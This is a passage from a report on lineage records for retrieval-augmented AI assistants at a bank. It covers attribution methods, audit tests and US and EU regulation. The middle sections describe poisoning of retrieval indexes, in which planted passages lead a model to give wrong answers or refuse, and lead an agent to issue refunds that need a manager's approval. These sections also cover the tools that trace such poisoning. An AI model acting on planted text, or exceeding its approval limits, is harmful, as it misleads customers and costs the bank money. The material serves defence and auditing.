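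This benchmark also differs from a test of influence, because GPT-5.6 proposed the correct answers after reading each history, and people then checked them. Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. In runs by open models, some of the small stand-ins found the labelled sources more accurately than the acting model's own gradients did, even though the stand-ins were less likely to choose the same action. That result makes sense if the labels reflect what a careful reader would consider the basis for an action, but it would be odd if they reflected what influenced the acting model.

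*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) addresses influence more directly. Its example is an agent that grants a refund against normal business rules because it retrieved a memory of positive feedback for an earlier refund. Such a run may contain no apparent error, so a search for the step that failed could miss the memory.

*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model compares what the user expected with what the agent produced, then works backwards through the record to the earliest step that could explain the difference. The model relies mainly on the agent's written reasoning, which may cite a source ("According to the KB"). This takes little computation, but because the reasoning is itself generated text, it can only suggest which source influenced the answer.

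#### Long runs

In a long agent run, unlike a single answer, a passage can also influence the result through earlier steps, so deleting it from the final context measures only its direct effect on the last step. Suppose the agent's first search returned the old memo, which led it to look up the waiver rules, and it then issued the refund. If an investigator deleted only the memo from the final context, the agent might still issue the refund, because the waiver rules and its own notes would remain.

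To measure the memo's full effect, the investigator has to delete it where it first appeared and rerun the agent from that point. The agent may then make a search that it didn't make in the original run, so there is no recorded result to return. For a run of 40 model calls, testing each passage can also take up to 40 more calls, and repeating the tests to allow for random variation takes more still. For long runs, it is therefore sensible to find a few candidates with a method that needs less computation and do full reruns only for those.

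The record of the run may also differ from what the model received. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes agent software that deleted a third of all tool results, based on their position rather than their value, even though 93 percent of the available context was empty. When the agent could get the information another way, the deletions caused extra work but did not lower accuracy. An attribution method that runs on the full transcript could credit a result that was missing from the model's context at that step, which is another reason to store the exact context of each call.

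### Which method suits monitoring, and which suits an investigation?

Monitoring has to cover many answers quickly and with little compute, while an investigation of one answer can take hours. The table compares the methods for a context of 30 passages and includes each method's results for the two duplicates.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Result for the two duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities of the answer | 31 passes | 0 for each |
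| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities of the answer | More than a billion passes | 0.4 for each |
| ContextCite | Probabilities of the answer | 32 to 256 passes | Equal positive weights |
| MIRAGE | The model's weights | Tens of passes | Depends on the gradients |
| BLIP | Text output only | About 1.1 to 1.4 times the original answer in tests | One of the two |
| Window matching | Only the texts | No passes through the language model | The one with the closer wording |

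The bank's assistant handles 50,000 requests a day with 20,000 tokens of context each, so answering uses a billion input tokens a day. Running ContextCite with 32 removals on every answer would add 16 billion, since each removal keeps about half the context, while window matching adds none. In a replay of longer sessions, *LMLineage* needed about one second per turn on a single graphics processor. Without one, its running time was less predictable, taking up to 168 seconds for a long output with 41 documents.

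Window matching therefore suits monitoring, as long as nobody assumes that a matching passage caused the answer. It can flag sentences that resemble nothing in the context, which are worth checking whatever caused them. For actions that move money or change records, a bank could add the small-model method of Liu and colleagues, which takes a few seconds per question. Both methods will miss some sources, so an unflagged answer may still need checking.

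Rerunning the model is practical when the bank investigates the $35 charge. BLIP would quickly find a short extract that is enough to produce "$35". The bank should then search the stored context for every other passage that states the old fee, and remove them all at once. If the probability of "$35" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, those passages together account for most of the answer. If it stays near 0.9, the model probably learned the figure in training.

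As with a replay, the result applies to the original answer only if the provider still offers the model release that produced it.

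## How do lineage records help when an index has been poisoned?

So far, the misleading passages in the bank's index have been genuine but outdated documents. A poisoned chunk, by contrast, is one that someone has added or altered on purpose to make the system give a wrong answer or take a wrong action. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get text into a source that the pipeline indexes, such as a public web page or a shared folder. A lineage record can lead an investigator to the account that brought the passage in and to everything the passage reached, but it doesn't show whether the passage is true.

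### How can a few passages steer an answer?

An attack works if the search returns the planted passage for the target question and the passage leads the model to the attacker's answer. The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG has a success rate of over 90 percent with five planted passages per question, and that some later attacks need only one.

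Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Who Taught the Lie?*, using GPT-4o mini, now an old model, and a collection of 2.7 million texts. The attack succeeded for 96 percent of the target questions, although five planted passages make up less than 0.0002 percent of the collection. The small share hardly matters because the model receives only the few passages closest to the question. This system retrieved five, so the planted ones could fill the entire context.

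*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a much lower success rate in a newer test, which used 150 questions about UK building regulations. LightRAG answers from text chunks and from a graph of entities and relationships that it builds from the documents. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 questions, or 22 percent. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. LightRAG's context probably also contained more of the correct text.

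The search returned a poisoned passage every time, even when only one had been planted. A poisoned passage can therefore reach the model much more often than it changes the answer. When it does change the answer, the tone offers little indication. In He's tests, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3.

Contamination can also be accidental. An employee may save an unapproved draft in the folder of published policies. An agent may save a summary containing a mistake to the staff wiki, where the next indexing run collects it as a source. The assistant can then cite its own earlier mistake as independent confirmation. Investigators can use lineage records in much the same way in these cases, because the records don't depend on anyone's intent.

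### From the bad answer to the passage

Suppose reviewers find that the bank's agent refunded a customer $200 in late fees on 14 August, although such a refund needs a manager's approval. They use the request identifier in the payment record to find the stored context. Three of the eight passages in that context say that staff may refund up to $200 without approval, and all three come from a help page called "Refunds: quick guide".

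The investigator should first check whether the error came from the model's training. To do this, Zhang and colleagues ask the model the question again without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the index probably didn't cause the error. In tests with an unpoisoned index, the check correctly identified 97 percent of errors.

The investigator can then remove the three passages together and rerun the request, as with the duplicate fee pages. But the attacker may have planted more passages that ranked just below these three and would move up once they are gone. Specialised tracing methods therefore search the index as well as the stored context.

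*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first system for tracing these attacks. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the reported wrong answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside any passages the model flags and retrieves more until it has five that the model does not flag. Across three datasets and three kinds of attack, it missed at most 3.2 percent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the clean ones.

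RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, relies less on one model's judgement. It ranks the index by similarity to the question and takes the texts in groups of five. For each group, it asks the model the question with only those five texts as context. It stops when half the groups tested so far fail to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, the search ends with 20 candidates. RAGOrigin then scores each candidate *u*:

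score(*u*) = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3.

Similarity compares the embeddings of the text and the question. Relevance measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and influence measures how probable the text makes the wrong answer. The program rescales each score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before combining them. It then groups the combined scores into two clusters and treats the texts in the higher one as poisoned, so nobody has to set a threshold.

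RAGOrigin needs to look beyond the retrieved passages. When it examined only the top five, it missed 48 percent of the PoisonedRAG texts in one test, probably because it always splits the candidates into two clusters, even if all five are poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on nine attacks, five meant to produce a particular wrong answer and four meant to make the model refuse to answer. The table gives the ranges for two datasets.

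| Aim of the attack | System | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen wrong answer | RAGForensics | 0–1% | 2–6% |
| A chosen wrong answer | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% |
| A refusal | RAGForensics | 54–87% | 0–4% |
| A refusal | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% |

RAGForensics did badly on refusals because instructions inside the poisoned texts also misled the model judging them. ContextCite, the general attribution method, missed 24 to 36 percent of the poisoned texts in the same kind of test and flagged 24 to 36 percent of the clean ones. This is not surprising, because planted passages often repeat one claim and ContextCite handles repetition worst. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per error on a server with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

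#### How far can these error rates be trusted?

Both systems held up against attackers who knew how they worked. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7 percent of the texts written to deceive its judging model or pass as harmless. RAGOrigin's miss rate on the main dataset still rounded to zero when attackers diluted the poison with other text or optimized it to lower two of the three scores. Each system's designers also designed the attacks on it, so an outside attacker might find something they missed.

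The test data may also have been too easy. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question, word for word, in all 500 poisoned texts they examined from the RAGOrigin tests and in none of 9,500 clean texts. The RAGForensics tests used the same kind of poisoned text. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores are higher for texts closer to the question, so this cue probably contributed to its near-perfect results. Kumar and Sahaym did not rerun either system on poisoned texts that lacked the question.

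Later systems address other weaknesses. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces the error to a span of characters inside a chunk, because a chunk may contain one planted sentence among many useful ones. The system logs the exact text the model received. After someone reports a bad answer, it masks suspicious spans in that text, one set at a time, and reruns the model to see whether the error disappears. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need to know the wrong answer in advance, so it could screen passages before anyone complains. In the paper's own tests, the method was more accurate than RAGForensics and faster per question.

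All these teams planted the poison themselves, in experimental indexes. None of their studies traces an attack on a deployed system from a bad answer back to the account responsible, so it is unclear how well the methods would work with incomplete logs and an attack that was not staged for a test.

### From the passage to the account

Tracing methods look for passages that produce the wrong answer, whether or not those passages are malicious. RAGForensics would flag version 3 of the bank's fee policy because it makes the model more likely to answer "$35". Investigators need the ingestion record to tell an attack from a stale policy or a misplaced draft.

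The refund guide's chunk identifier leads to the file's hash and the indexing run of 2 August. If the record names the uploader, the investigator finds that a contractor's account added the page the previous evening, along with 14 others. All 15 pages are now suspect, including those that no one has complained about. The record doesn't identify who used the account, so the bank also needs its login records to find out whether someone stole the contractor's password or key.

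Many pipelines would not record who edited a poisoned file. If a nightly program copies files from a shared drive, the ingestion record may name only that program. The investigator then needs the drive's edit history, which the bank may keep for only a few weeks. Copying the last editor's name into the record at ingestion avoids this problem. For a page written by a model, the record should also name the request that generated it, so that the investigator can trace the page's sources.

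### Forward to everything the chunk reached

The refund of 14 August is unlikely to be the only one. The next query runs in the other direction, from the suspect chunks to every result they could have affected:

```text
to_check = suspect chunks, plus all chunks with the same text hash
reached  = empty set

while to_check is not empty:
    take one item X out of to_check
    if X is in reached, skip it
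    add X to reached

    for each summary, graph entry or new chunk made from X:
        add it to to_check

    for each model call whose context contained X:
        add its answer, tool calls, memory notes
        and saved files to to_check

return reached, sorted by type and date
```

The loop is necessary because outputs can become inputs. An agent may read the refund guide, save the note "refunds up to $200 need no approval", and retrieve that note for another request a week later. The second request never received the guide itself, so a search for requests that received the guide's chunks would miss it. The program keeps a set of the items it has already reached so that it doesn't loop forever when an answer has become one of its own sources.

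Memory can also make an attack stronger over time. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent takes a harmful action, nobody objects, and the agent stores the action as a successful example to follow. The bank's forward query must therefore cover notes about refunds as well as notes that quote the guide.

Finding the answers affected by a poisoned guide requires a list of the items in each context, since citations alone would miss answers that used the guide without citing it. The investigator also has to search separately for near-copies of the guide, because their hashes don't match the original's.

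The query returns everything that was exposed to the poison, which is usually more than the poison changed. Suppose it returns 640 answers, 41 refunds and 12 memory notes. Some of those answers were about other fees, and the guide only appeared in the search results. The bank could first rerun the 41 refund requests with recorded tool results and without the suspect items, because a wrong refund costs money. It could then review the answers that contain the $200 rule.

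### Quarantine, rebuilding and correction

The bank can start containment before it has finished the investigation:

1. Hide the suspect chunks from search but keep their text, which is now evidence.
2. Suspend the account and the job that copies its files. Otherwise the next indexing run may bring the page back.
3. Pause automatic refunds until the forward query has finished.
4. Rebuild the affected part of the index from approved files, including summaries, graph entries and caches made from the suspect pages.
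5. Delete or correct the memory notes on the list.
6. Ask the affected questions again. If a wrong answer persists, either some poison remains or the error came from the model.
7. Correct the wrong answers and refunds, tell the customers and staff who received them, and record what the bank changed.

At first, hiding a suspect document is better than deleting it, because the report of a wrong answer may be false. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could report correct answers as wrong to get good documents removed, and recommend human review before removal. Deleting whole chunks can also remove useful text, but Cui and Liu point out that leaving a short planted span in place is risky too, since it may resurface when the bank splits its documents differently.

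The memory step is difficult if notes have no recorded origin. As a fallback, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks stored memories by how much they affect the harmful behaviour and how unusual they look among the others. Removing the top-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success in tests on question answering and a longer interactive task. With lineage records, the bank could find the refund notes directly and would need the ranking only for copies missing from those records.

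### Can provenance keep poison out?

The pipeline can also use these records to screen documents at ingestion. A publisher signs the hash of a document with a private key, and the pipeline checks the signature against a list of publishers it trusts. The bank might give signed policies the highest trust level, staff pages a lower one and web pages the lowest, and let an agent issue refunds only on the basis of signed policies. The agent could then have used the refund guide to answer questions but not to approve a payment.

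*Data Provenance*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, recommends measures of this kind, including digital signatures, hashing and scores based on citation counts or institutional affiliation, but it gives no test results. He tested a simple gate that compared each retrieved chunk with a manifest, a list of approved documents and their hashes. In the main set-up, the gate caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, but it passed that test by only 0.36 percentage points. A variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points.

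The gate excludes anything not on the list, regardless of content, so it blocks a genuine new amendment as well as a planted page until they are listed. This matters in building regulations, where an attacker can imitate an amendment. In a smaller test, He planted fabricated amendment notices in the undefended system, and all 18 answers repeated them.

The gate also let through content from documents it had blocked. He left a genuine amendment off the manifest, expecting the answers that depended on it to get worse. They didn't, because the amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases. The gate had blocked the amendment's chunks, but LightRAG had already copied their content into its descriptions of entities and relationships, which don't record the source document. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. An approval check therefore has to run before indexing,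 or every derived text has to keep a link to its origin.

Adding a check on the answer reduced accuracy on clean questions much more, by up to 74 points. The check withheld an answer unless the cited evidence confirmed it. With it, the system refused 69 to 80 percent of poisoned questions. In the main experiment, the check never detected a contradiction and withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them.

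#### What do content filters cost?

Filters that read the text of passages could in principle catch poison from a trusted account. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published tests of defences and found that 12 did not report how many good documents the defence blocked in the form people would use. They then ran several filters on PoisonedRAG's texts, first as released and then with the target question removed. The last row of the table is a trivial check for the question's wording.

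| Filter | Poison missed | Good documents blocked | Poison missed, question removed | Good documents blocked, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
| Question check only | 0.0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

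The trivial check does as well as the best filter until the question is removed from the poisoned texts, so a good score on the original texts is weak evidence that a filter recognises false content. With the question removed, TrustRAG still caught most of the poison, but it also blocked about one in seven good documents, and two in three when the documents were financial. Each result rests on 40 questions, and Kumar and Sahaym used their own versions of most of the filters. When they ran TrustRAG's original code, it removed 98 percent of the poison that lacked the question, along with 12 percent of the good passages.

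#### A trusted source can still mislead

Signatures and trust levels stop unknown writers but not an attacker who has taken over a trusted publisher's account, because the signature on the planted page is valid. Requiring a second person's approval helps. In *ContextNest*, a steward reviews each document before publication, the rules separate writing from approving, and agents can read only published versions. An attacker then needs two accounts, or one account and an inattentive reviewer. The system's published attack test used outdated versions, not planted text, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

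A true document can also mislead. Suppose the real policy says that staff may refund up to $200 without approval when the bank caused the late payment. Someone adds a help page that quotes only the words before "when" and links to the policy. The quotation is accurate, the policy's signature is valid, and a content filter would find no false statement. A reviewer could catch the omission by checking the quotation against the policy, provided the lineage record identifies the version and passage the help page quoted.

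## What do auditors, validators and regulators ask for?

The bank's staff investigated the late fee and the poisoned refund guide because they knew something had gone wrong. Outside reviewers usually start without a known error, so they all need evidence about answers that nobody has complained about. A validator, who is independent of the developers, checks whether the assistant is fit for its stated use. An internal auditor checks whether the developers and validators followed sound procedures. An examiner from a regulator assesses whether the bank controls its risks.

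### Why does a validation go out of date?

Classical validation suits models such as those that predict loan defaults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides it into three parts. The validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, compares its outputs with what later happened, and monitors its performance as products, customers or markets change. Validators normally do most of this work before the bank first uses the model. The results stay useful while the model and the borrowers remain roughly the same.

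A retrieval-augmented assistant can start giving wrong answers while its model stays the same. Suppose a validator asked the bank's assistant 200 questions on 15 June and got 200 correct answers, including a late fee of $35. By 3 July that answer was wrong because the fee had changed, although nobody had touched the model, prompt, code or index. In August, someone added one help page to the index, and the agent began to approve refunds that needed a manager's approval.

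The monitoring part of classical validation allows for changes in products and in the relevance of data, but documents can change too often for it to keep up. A bank might recalibrate a credit model once a year, but its staff may edit the policy folder every day, and no validator can repeat 200 questions after every edit. It makes more sense to validate the process that keeps the index current and to sample the resulting answers.

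### What have US bank regulators written?

On 17 April 2026 three US agencies replaced their guidance on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2 supersedes SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on which banks had built their validation teams. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, rescinds the OCC's 2011 bulletin and its examiners' handbook on the subject.

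The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to a footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such tools. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

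The exclusion may not cover the whole pipeline. The guidance still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies have not addressed rerankers, but a bank could reasonably treat a reranker as a model and validate it with traditional methods, because it produces a numerical score for a passage's relevance to a question.

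In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They don't appear to have issued it by the end of November. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, as FedScoop reported in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

In October, two people told Reuters that examiners at all three agencies had begun asking whether banks could clearly track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to the *Khaleej Times* article *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies declined to comment.

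#### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published a framework that covers generative and agentic AI, and announced it in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is. The framework lists sixteen topics for examiners to consider, including data governance, testing, internal audit, and documentation and auditability (OCC, 2026).

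The framework creates no requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC also doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A bank can still use it to predict what an examiner will ask.

The closest match to a lineage record is in *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law-firm summary in the National Law Review. It lists "records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the framework's considerations, and advises banks to be able to preserve prompts and activity logs after an incident. For the bank's assistant, a saved prompt is enough only if it contains the full context, including the retrieved passages as well as the customer's question.

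The framework also ranks the risk of each use by seven factors, including provenance and explainability, but it uses these two terms differently from the lineage field. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that provenance here concerns the system, for instance whether the bank built the model or relies on a third party. Explainability, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), concerns whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties, such as telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan. A bank could satisfy both and still be unable to identify which version of a policy an answer relied on.

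Other parts of the framework are hard to apply without document lineage. The OCC names false statements about fees as a compliance risk. Legal 500 reports that after such an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the corrections are complete. For the late fee, this means finding every customer whose answer or charge depended on version 3 after 1 July.

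The OCC also suggests that a bank document, in testable terms, what each system is for and which data it may access. Activity outside that purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the bank can compare its logs with the permitted scope. For example, if the bank has approved the fee assistant to read only retail policies, a personnel memo in a stored context shows that the access filter failed, even if the answer is correct.

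#### How much evidence for which use?

The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure. Crowell & Moring reproduce the OCC's four illustrative tiers, from critical to low. The table applies them to four possible uses of the bank's policy index. These tier assignments are an interpretation, since the OCC assigns no fixed tier to any of these uses.

| Use of the index | Likely tier | Reason |
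|---|---|---|
| An agent posts fees and issues refunds without approval | 1 (critical) or 2 (high) | It acts directly, but the bank can reverse small sums |
| An assistant writes to customers about fees | 2 (high) | The OCC lists communications that an agent initiates |
| A tool finds passages for staff, who approve each decision | 3 (moderate) | A person reviews the output before anyone uses it |
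| Staff ask general questions that involve no customer data | 4 (low) | The tool takes no action |

All four uses can draw on the same chunks, so the ingestion part of the record, which identifies the version of each chunk, has to be good enough for the highest tier. The bank can vary only what it stores for each request.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or third-party modifications. A new version of a policy is not on this list, but it changes a retrieval system's behaviour in the same way, so a validator would do well to add it.

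#### What happens to a bank without these records?

The OCC and the FDIC would probably do nothing about a missing record if it were a bank's only problem. A "matter requiring attention" is a formal finding that a bank has to correct a weakness. Under rules that took effect on 2 November, the two agencies can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets the rules' criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that a departure from the framework is not enough by itself to justify a finding.

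The bank may breach consumer law by telling a customer that a $25 fee is $35, whether a clerk or a model made the mistake, and renting the system from a vendor doesn't generally shift responsibility. The provenance record determines how quickly the bank can find the other customers it overcharged. The bank can't reconstruct an answer from data that only the vendor holds, so the contract should guarantee access to stored contexts and notice of changes to the model, the embeddings or the chunking.

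### What does the EU AI Act require?

Unlike the US texts, the European Union's AI Act makes logging mandatory, but only for high-risk systems. Three of its articles are relevant.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation.
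- Article 19 requires the provider, which is usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its control. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires of them.

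A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits and helping courts research the law.

Using retrieval doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. If the bank operated in the EU, an assistant that only explains late fees would probably fall outside the annex. If the bank used the same index and model to assess whether a person qualifies for a loan, the logging duties would very likely apply.

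Article 12 requires logs for remote biometric identification systems to include "the reference database against which input data has been checked". When a camera system compares a face in a crowd with a watchlist, for example, the log has to show which watchlist it used. The same paragraph requires logs to record the start and end of each use, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These requirements do not apply to RAG in general, though readers who work on retrieval could easily mistake the "reference database" for a RAG index.

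For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. One could argue that Article 12 requires a loan assistant's log to identify the retrieved passages, because without them nobody could recognise a risk caused by an outdated lending rule. That reading fits the article's purpose, but no court has tested it, and a provider could argue that recording inputs and outputs is enough.

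### Can a bank keep the log and erase the customer?

Lineage records are most useful when they are complete and permanent, but privacy law favours collecting little data and deleting it early. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in several situations, for example when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

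Suppose a customer in the EU asks for erasure two months after a loan assistant handled her application. The AI Act's six-month minimum gives the bank a reason to keep the log the Act requires, but a weaker reason to keep every word of the context, which the Act doesn't expressly require. After six months the bank needs another justification, such as the period in which the customer could still sue. Articles 19 and 26 also make the minimum subject to data protection law, so the bank can't treat it as permission to store anything it likes.

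The bank can ease the conflict by storing the parts separately:

| Part of the record | What it reveals about the customer | When the bank can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passages and their versions | Usually nothing | When no answer based on them is open to dispute |
| The customer's question, account details and answer | A great deal | When the retention period for that use ends |
| Request number, passage identifiers and time | That this customer made a request, for as long as the number leads to her account | With the question, or later if the bank cuts the link to the account |
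| Hash of the full context | Possibly more than it seems | With the question, unless the hash includes a secret |

If the bank deletes only the question, the account details and the answer, it can still prove that request q-7731 received version 3 of the fee policy. That is enough to investigate a stale index, but not to settle a dispute about what the assistant told this customer.

A hash can leak the data behind it when there are few possible values. There are ten billion ten-digit account numbers, and a fast graphics processor can hash that many in seconds, so anyone with the bare hash of an account number can find the number by trying them all. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it, storing that value with the record, and deleting both together. The old hash stays in the chain and later entries can still be verified, but nobody can recover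 the data from it. Destroying the record's encryption keys has a similar effect.

Lineage also makes complete erasure possible. Deleting a customer's complaint letter from the index leaves copies in stored contexts, summaries, caches and agents' notes. The forward query that found the effects of the poisoned refund guide would find these copies too. Without lineage records, the bank might confirm in good faith an erasure that it had only partly carried out.

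### Four tests a validator can run

A list of logged fields, however long, doesn't show a validator that the bank can link those fields when someone needs them. The following tests produce results that the validator can count.

#### Reconstruct a random sample of answers

The validator draws past answers at random and asks the bank to reconstruct each one. It helps to agree beforehand on what counts as success. A strict definition would require the bank to produce the exact context, the version of every passage, matching hashes, the answer and any tool calls, all within two hours. The model doesn't have to give the same answer when rerun, because its output can differ for reasons unrelated to the record.

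If every reconstruction succeeds, simple arithmetic gives a limit on the failure rate. Let *p* be the true share of answers that the bank can't reconstruct. The chance that *n* random answers all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5 percent and *n* is 59, the chance of no failures is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. A bank with a failure rate of 5 percent or more would pass less than one time in twenty, so after 59 successes the validator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 5 percent. Fifty-eight answers are slightly too few, because the chance is then 0.051.

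| Failure rate to rule out | Answers that must all succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The bank handles 50,000 requests a day, so even with a 5 percent limit, up to 2,500 of them could be impossible to reconstruct.

If one of the 59 answers fails, the upper limit rises to about 7.8 percent, and the validator can no longer rule out a failure rate of 5 percent. To rule it out while allowing one failure, the validator needs 93 answers and has to choose that number in advance. If the validator instead plans for 59 and extends the sample to 93 only after a failure, a bank with a failure rate of exactly 5 percent gets a second chance and would pass about 7.5 percent of the time.

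As with the coverage ratio, the list of requests has to come from outside the lineage store, such as from the web server or the payment system. The sample should also cover the whole period. If the bank deletes contexts after 30 days, about two-thirds of a random sample from the past 90 days will fail, and the validator will have found a retention problem.

Rare but important cases need their own sample. If 1 percent of requests lead to a payment, a sample of 59 requests has a 55 percent chance of including none of them, so the validator can draw another 59 from the payments alone. Short outages are also easy to miss. If the logger failed for one whole day out of 90, a sample of 59 has a 52 percent chance of including no requests from that day. A daily comparison of requests and records would reveal the failure at once.

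#### Trace a withdrawn document forward

The validator picks a document that the bank has withdrawn and asks for a list of every answer, action and stored note that the document reached. The hard part is judging whether the list is complete, since nobody knows everything it should contain.

The validator can get around this by planting known cases. Before the withdrawal, the validator makes 20 test requests, and the bank's staff don't know which requests these are. Some retrieve the document directly. In others, an agent saves a note about the document and a later request retrieves only the note. If the staff's list contains 14 of the 20 and all six missing requests went through notes, the validator has measured the gap and found its likely cause.

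Finding all 20 would be a good result, but by the same arithmetic it would show only that the miss rate for such cases is below about 14 percent. The validator should also check how many unrelated requests are on the list, because staff could find all 20 by returning every request from that month, which would not help the bank decide whom to contact.

#### Seed a known change and time its arrival

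To test for a stale index, the validator needs a harmless document in the same folder as the real policies, because other folders may be indexed on a different schedule. The document might state that the reference code for a fictitious form is K7-0421. The validator changes the code, records the time and asks the assistant for the code every five minutes. The delay is the time from the change until the assistant gives the new code and no longer gives the old one.

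A single trial can mislead because the delay depends on when the change is made. If the indexing job runs at 2 a.m., a change made at 1 a.m. arrives within about an hour, but one made at 9 a.m. takes 17 hours, so the validator should make changes at random times. A program can run 59 such trials over a few weeks. If all of them finish within the bank's stated limit, the share of late changes in similar conditions is probably below 5 percent.

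The test should also cover deletions and future-dated changes. The validator can delete the document and time how long the assistant keeps quoting it, and can publish a version that takes effect next week and check that the assistant doesn't use it early. A test document has no copies on help pages or in agents' notes, so this test measures only the refresh. Finding older duplicates of real policies requires the forward trace.

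Of the four tests, this one would have been most likely to reveal the eight-day lag before it cost any customer $10. It is also the easiest to automate, so the bank could run it daily.

#### Check citations for support and for use

The validator can check whether the cited passages support the statements in a sample of stored answers, then change a value in the stored context and regenerate the answer to see whether it changes to match. The two results belong in separate columns of the report because the checks test different things.

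Unlike the reconstruction test, the sampling is certain to turn up some failures, and it aims to estimate their rate. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen statements have support, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 88 percent. Halving its width takes four times as many statements, or 400. Statements from one answer tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 statements from 40 long answers carry less information than 400 from separate answers. The interval also doesn't account for the judge's errors, which the validator has to measure against human labels.

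A bank can repeat the reconstruction and citation tests every quarter and after it replaces the embedding model, adds a large collection or learns that the provider has updated the language model. The April 2026 guidance likewise allows validation frequency to depend on how often and how extensively a model changes.

### The case against recording everything

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping these records for a system of this size. The 58 terabytes a year estimated earlier for agents, before removing repetition, would cost about $1,160 a month to store at $0.02 per gigabyte. The larger costs are engineers to keep identifiers consistent across systems, staff to control access, and lawyers who may have to search the records in a dispute.

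Privacy is a stronger objection. A lineage store holds in one place text that access rules keep separate elsewhere. An engineer who can open stored contexts to debug the search could read both a customer's hardship letter and an internal investigation. A bank that records everything to control one risk also creates a new target for thieves. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC's own framework lists sensitive information in prompts and logs as a risk.

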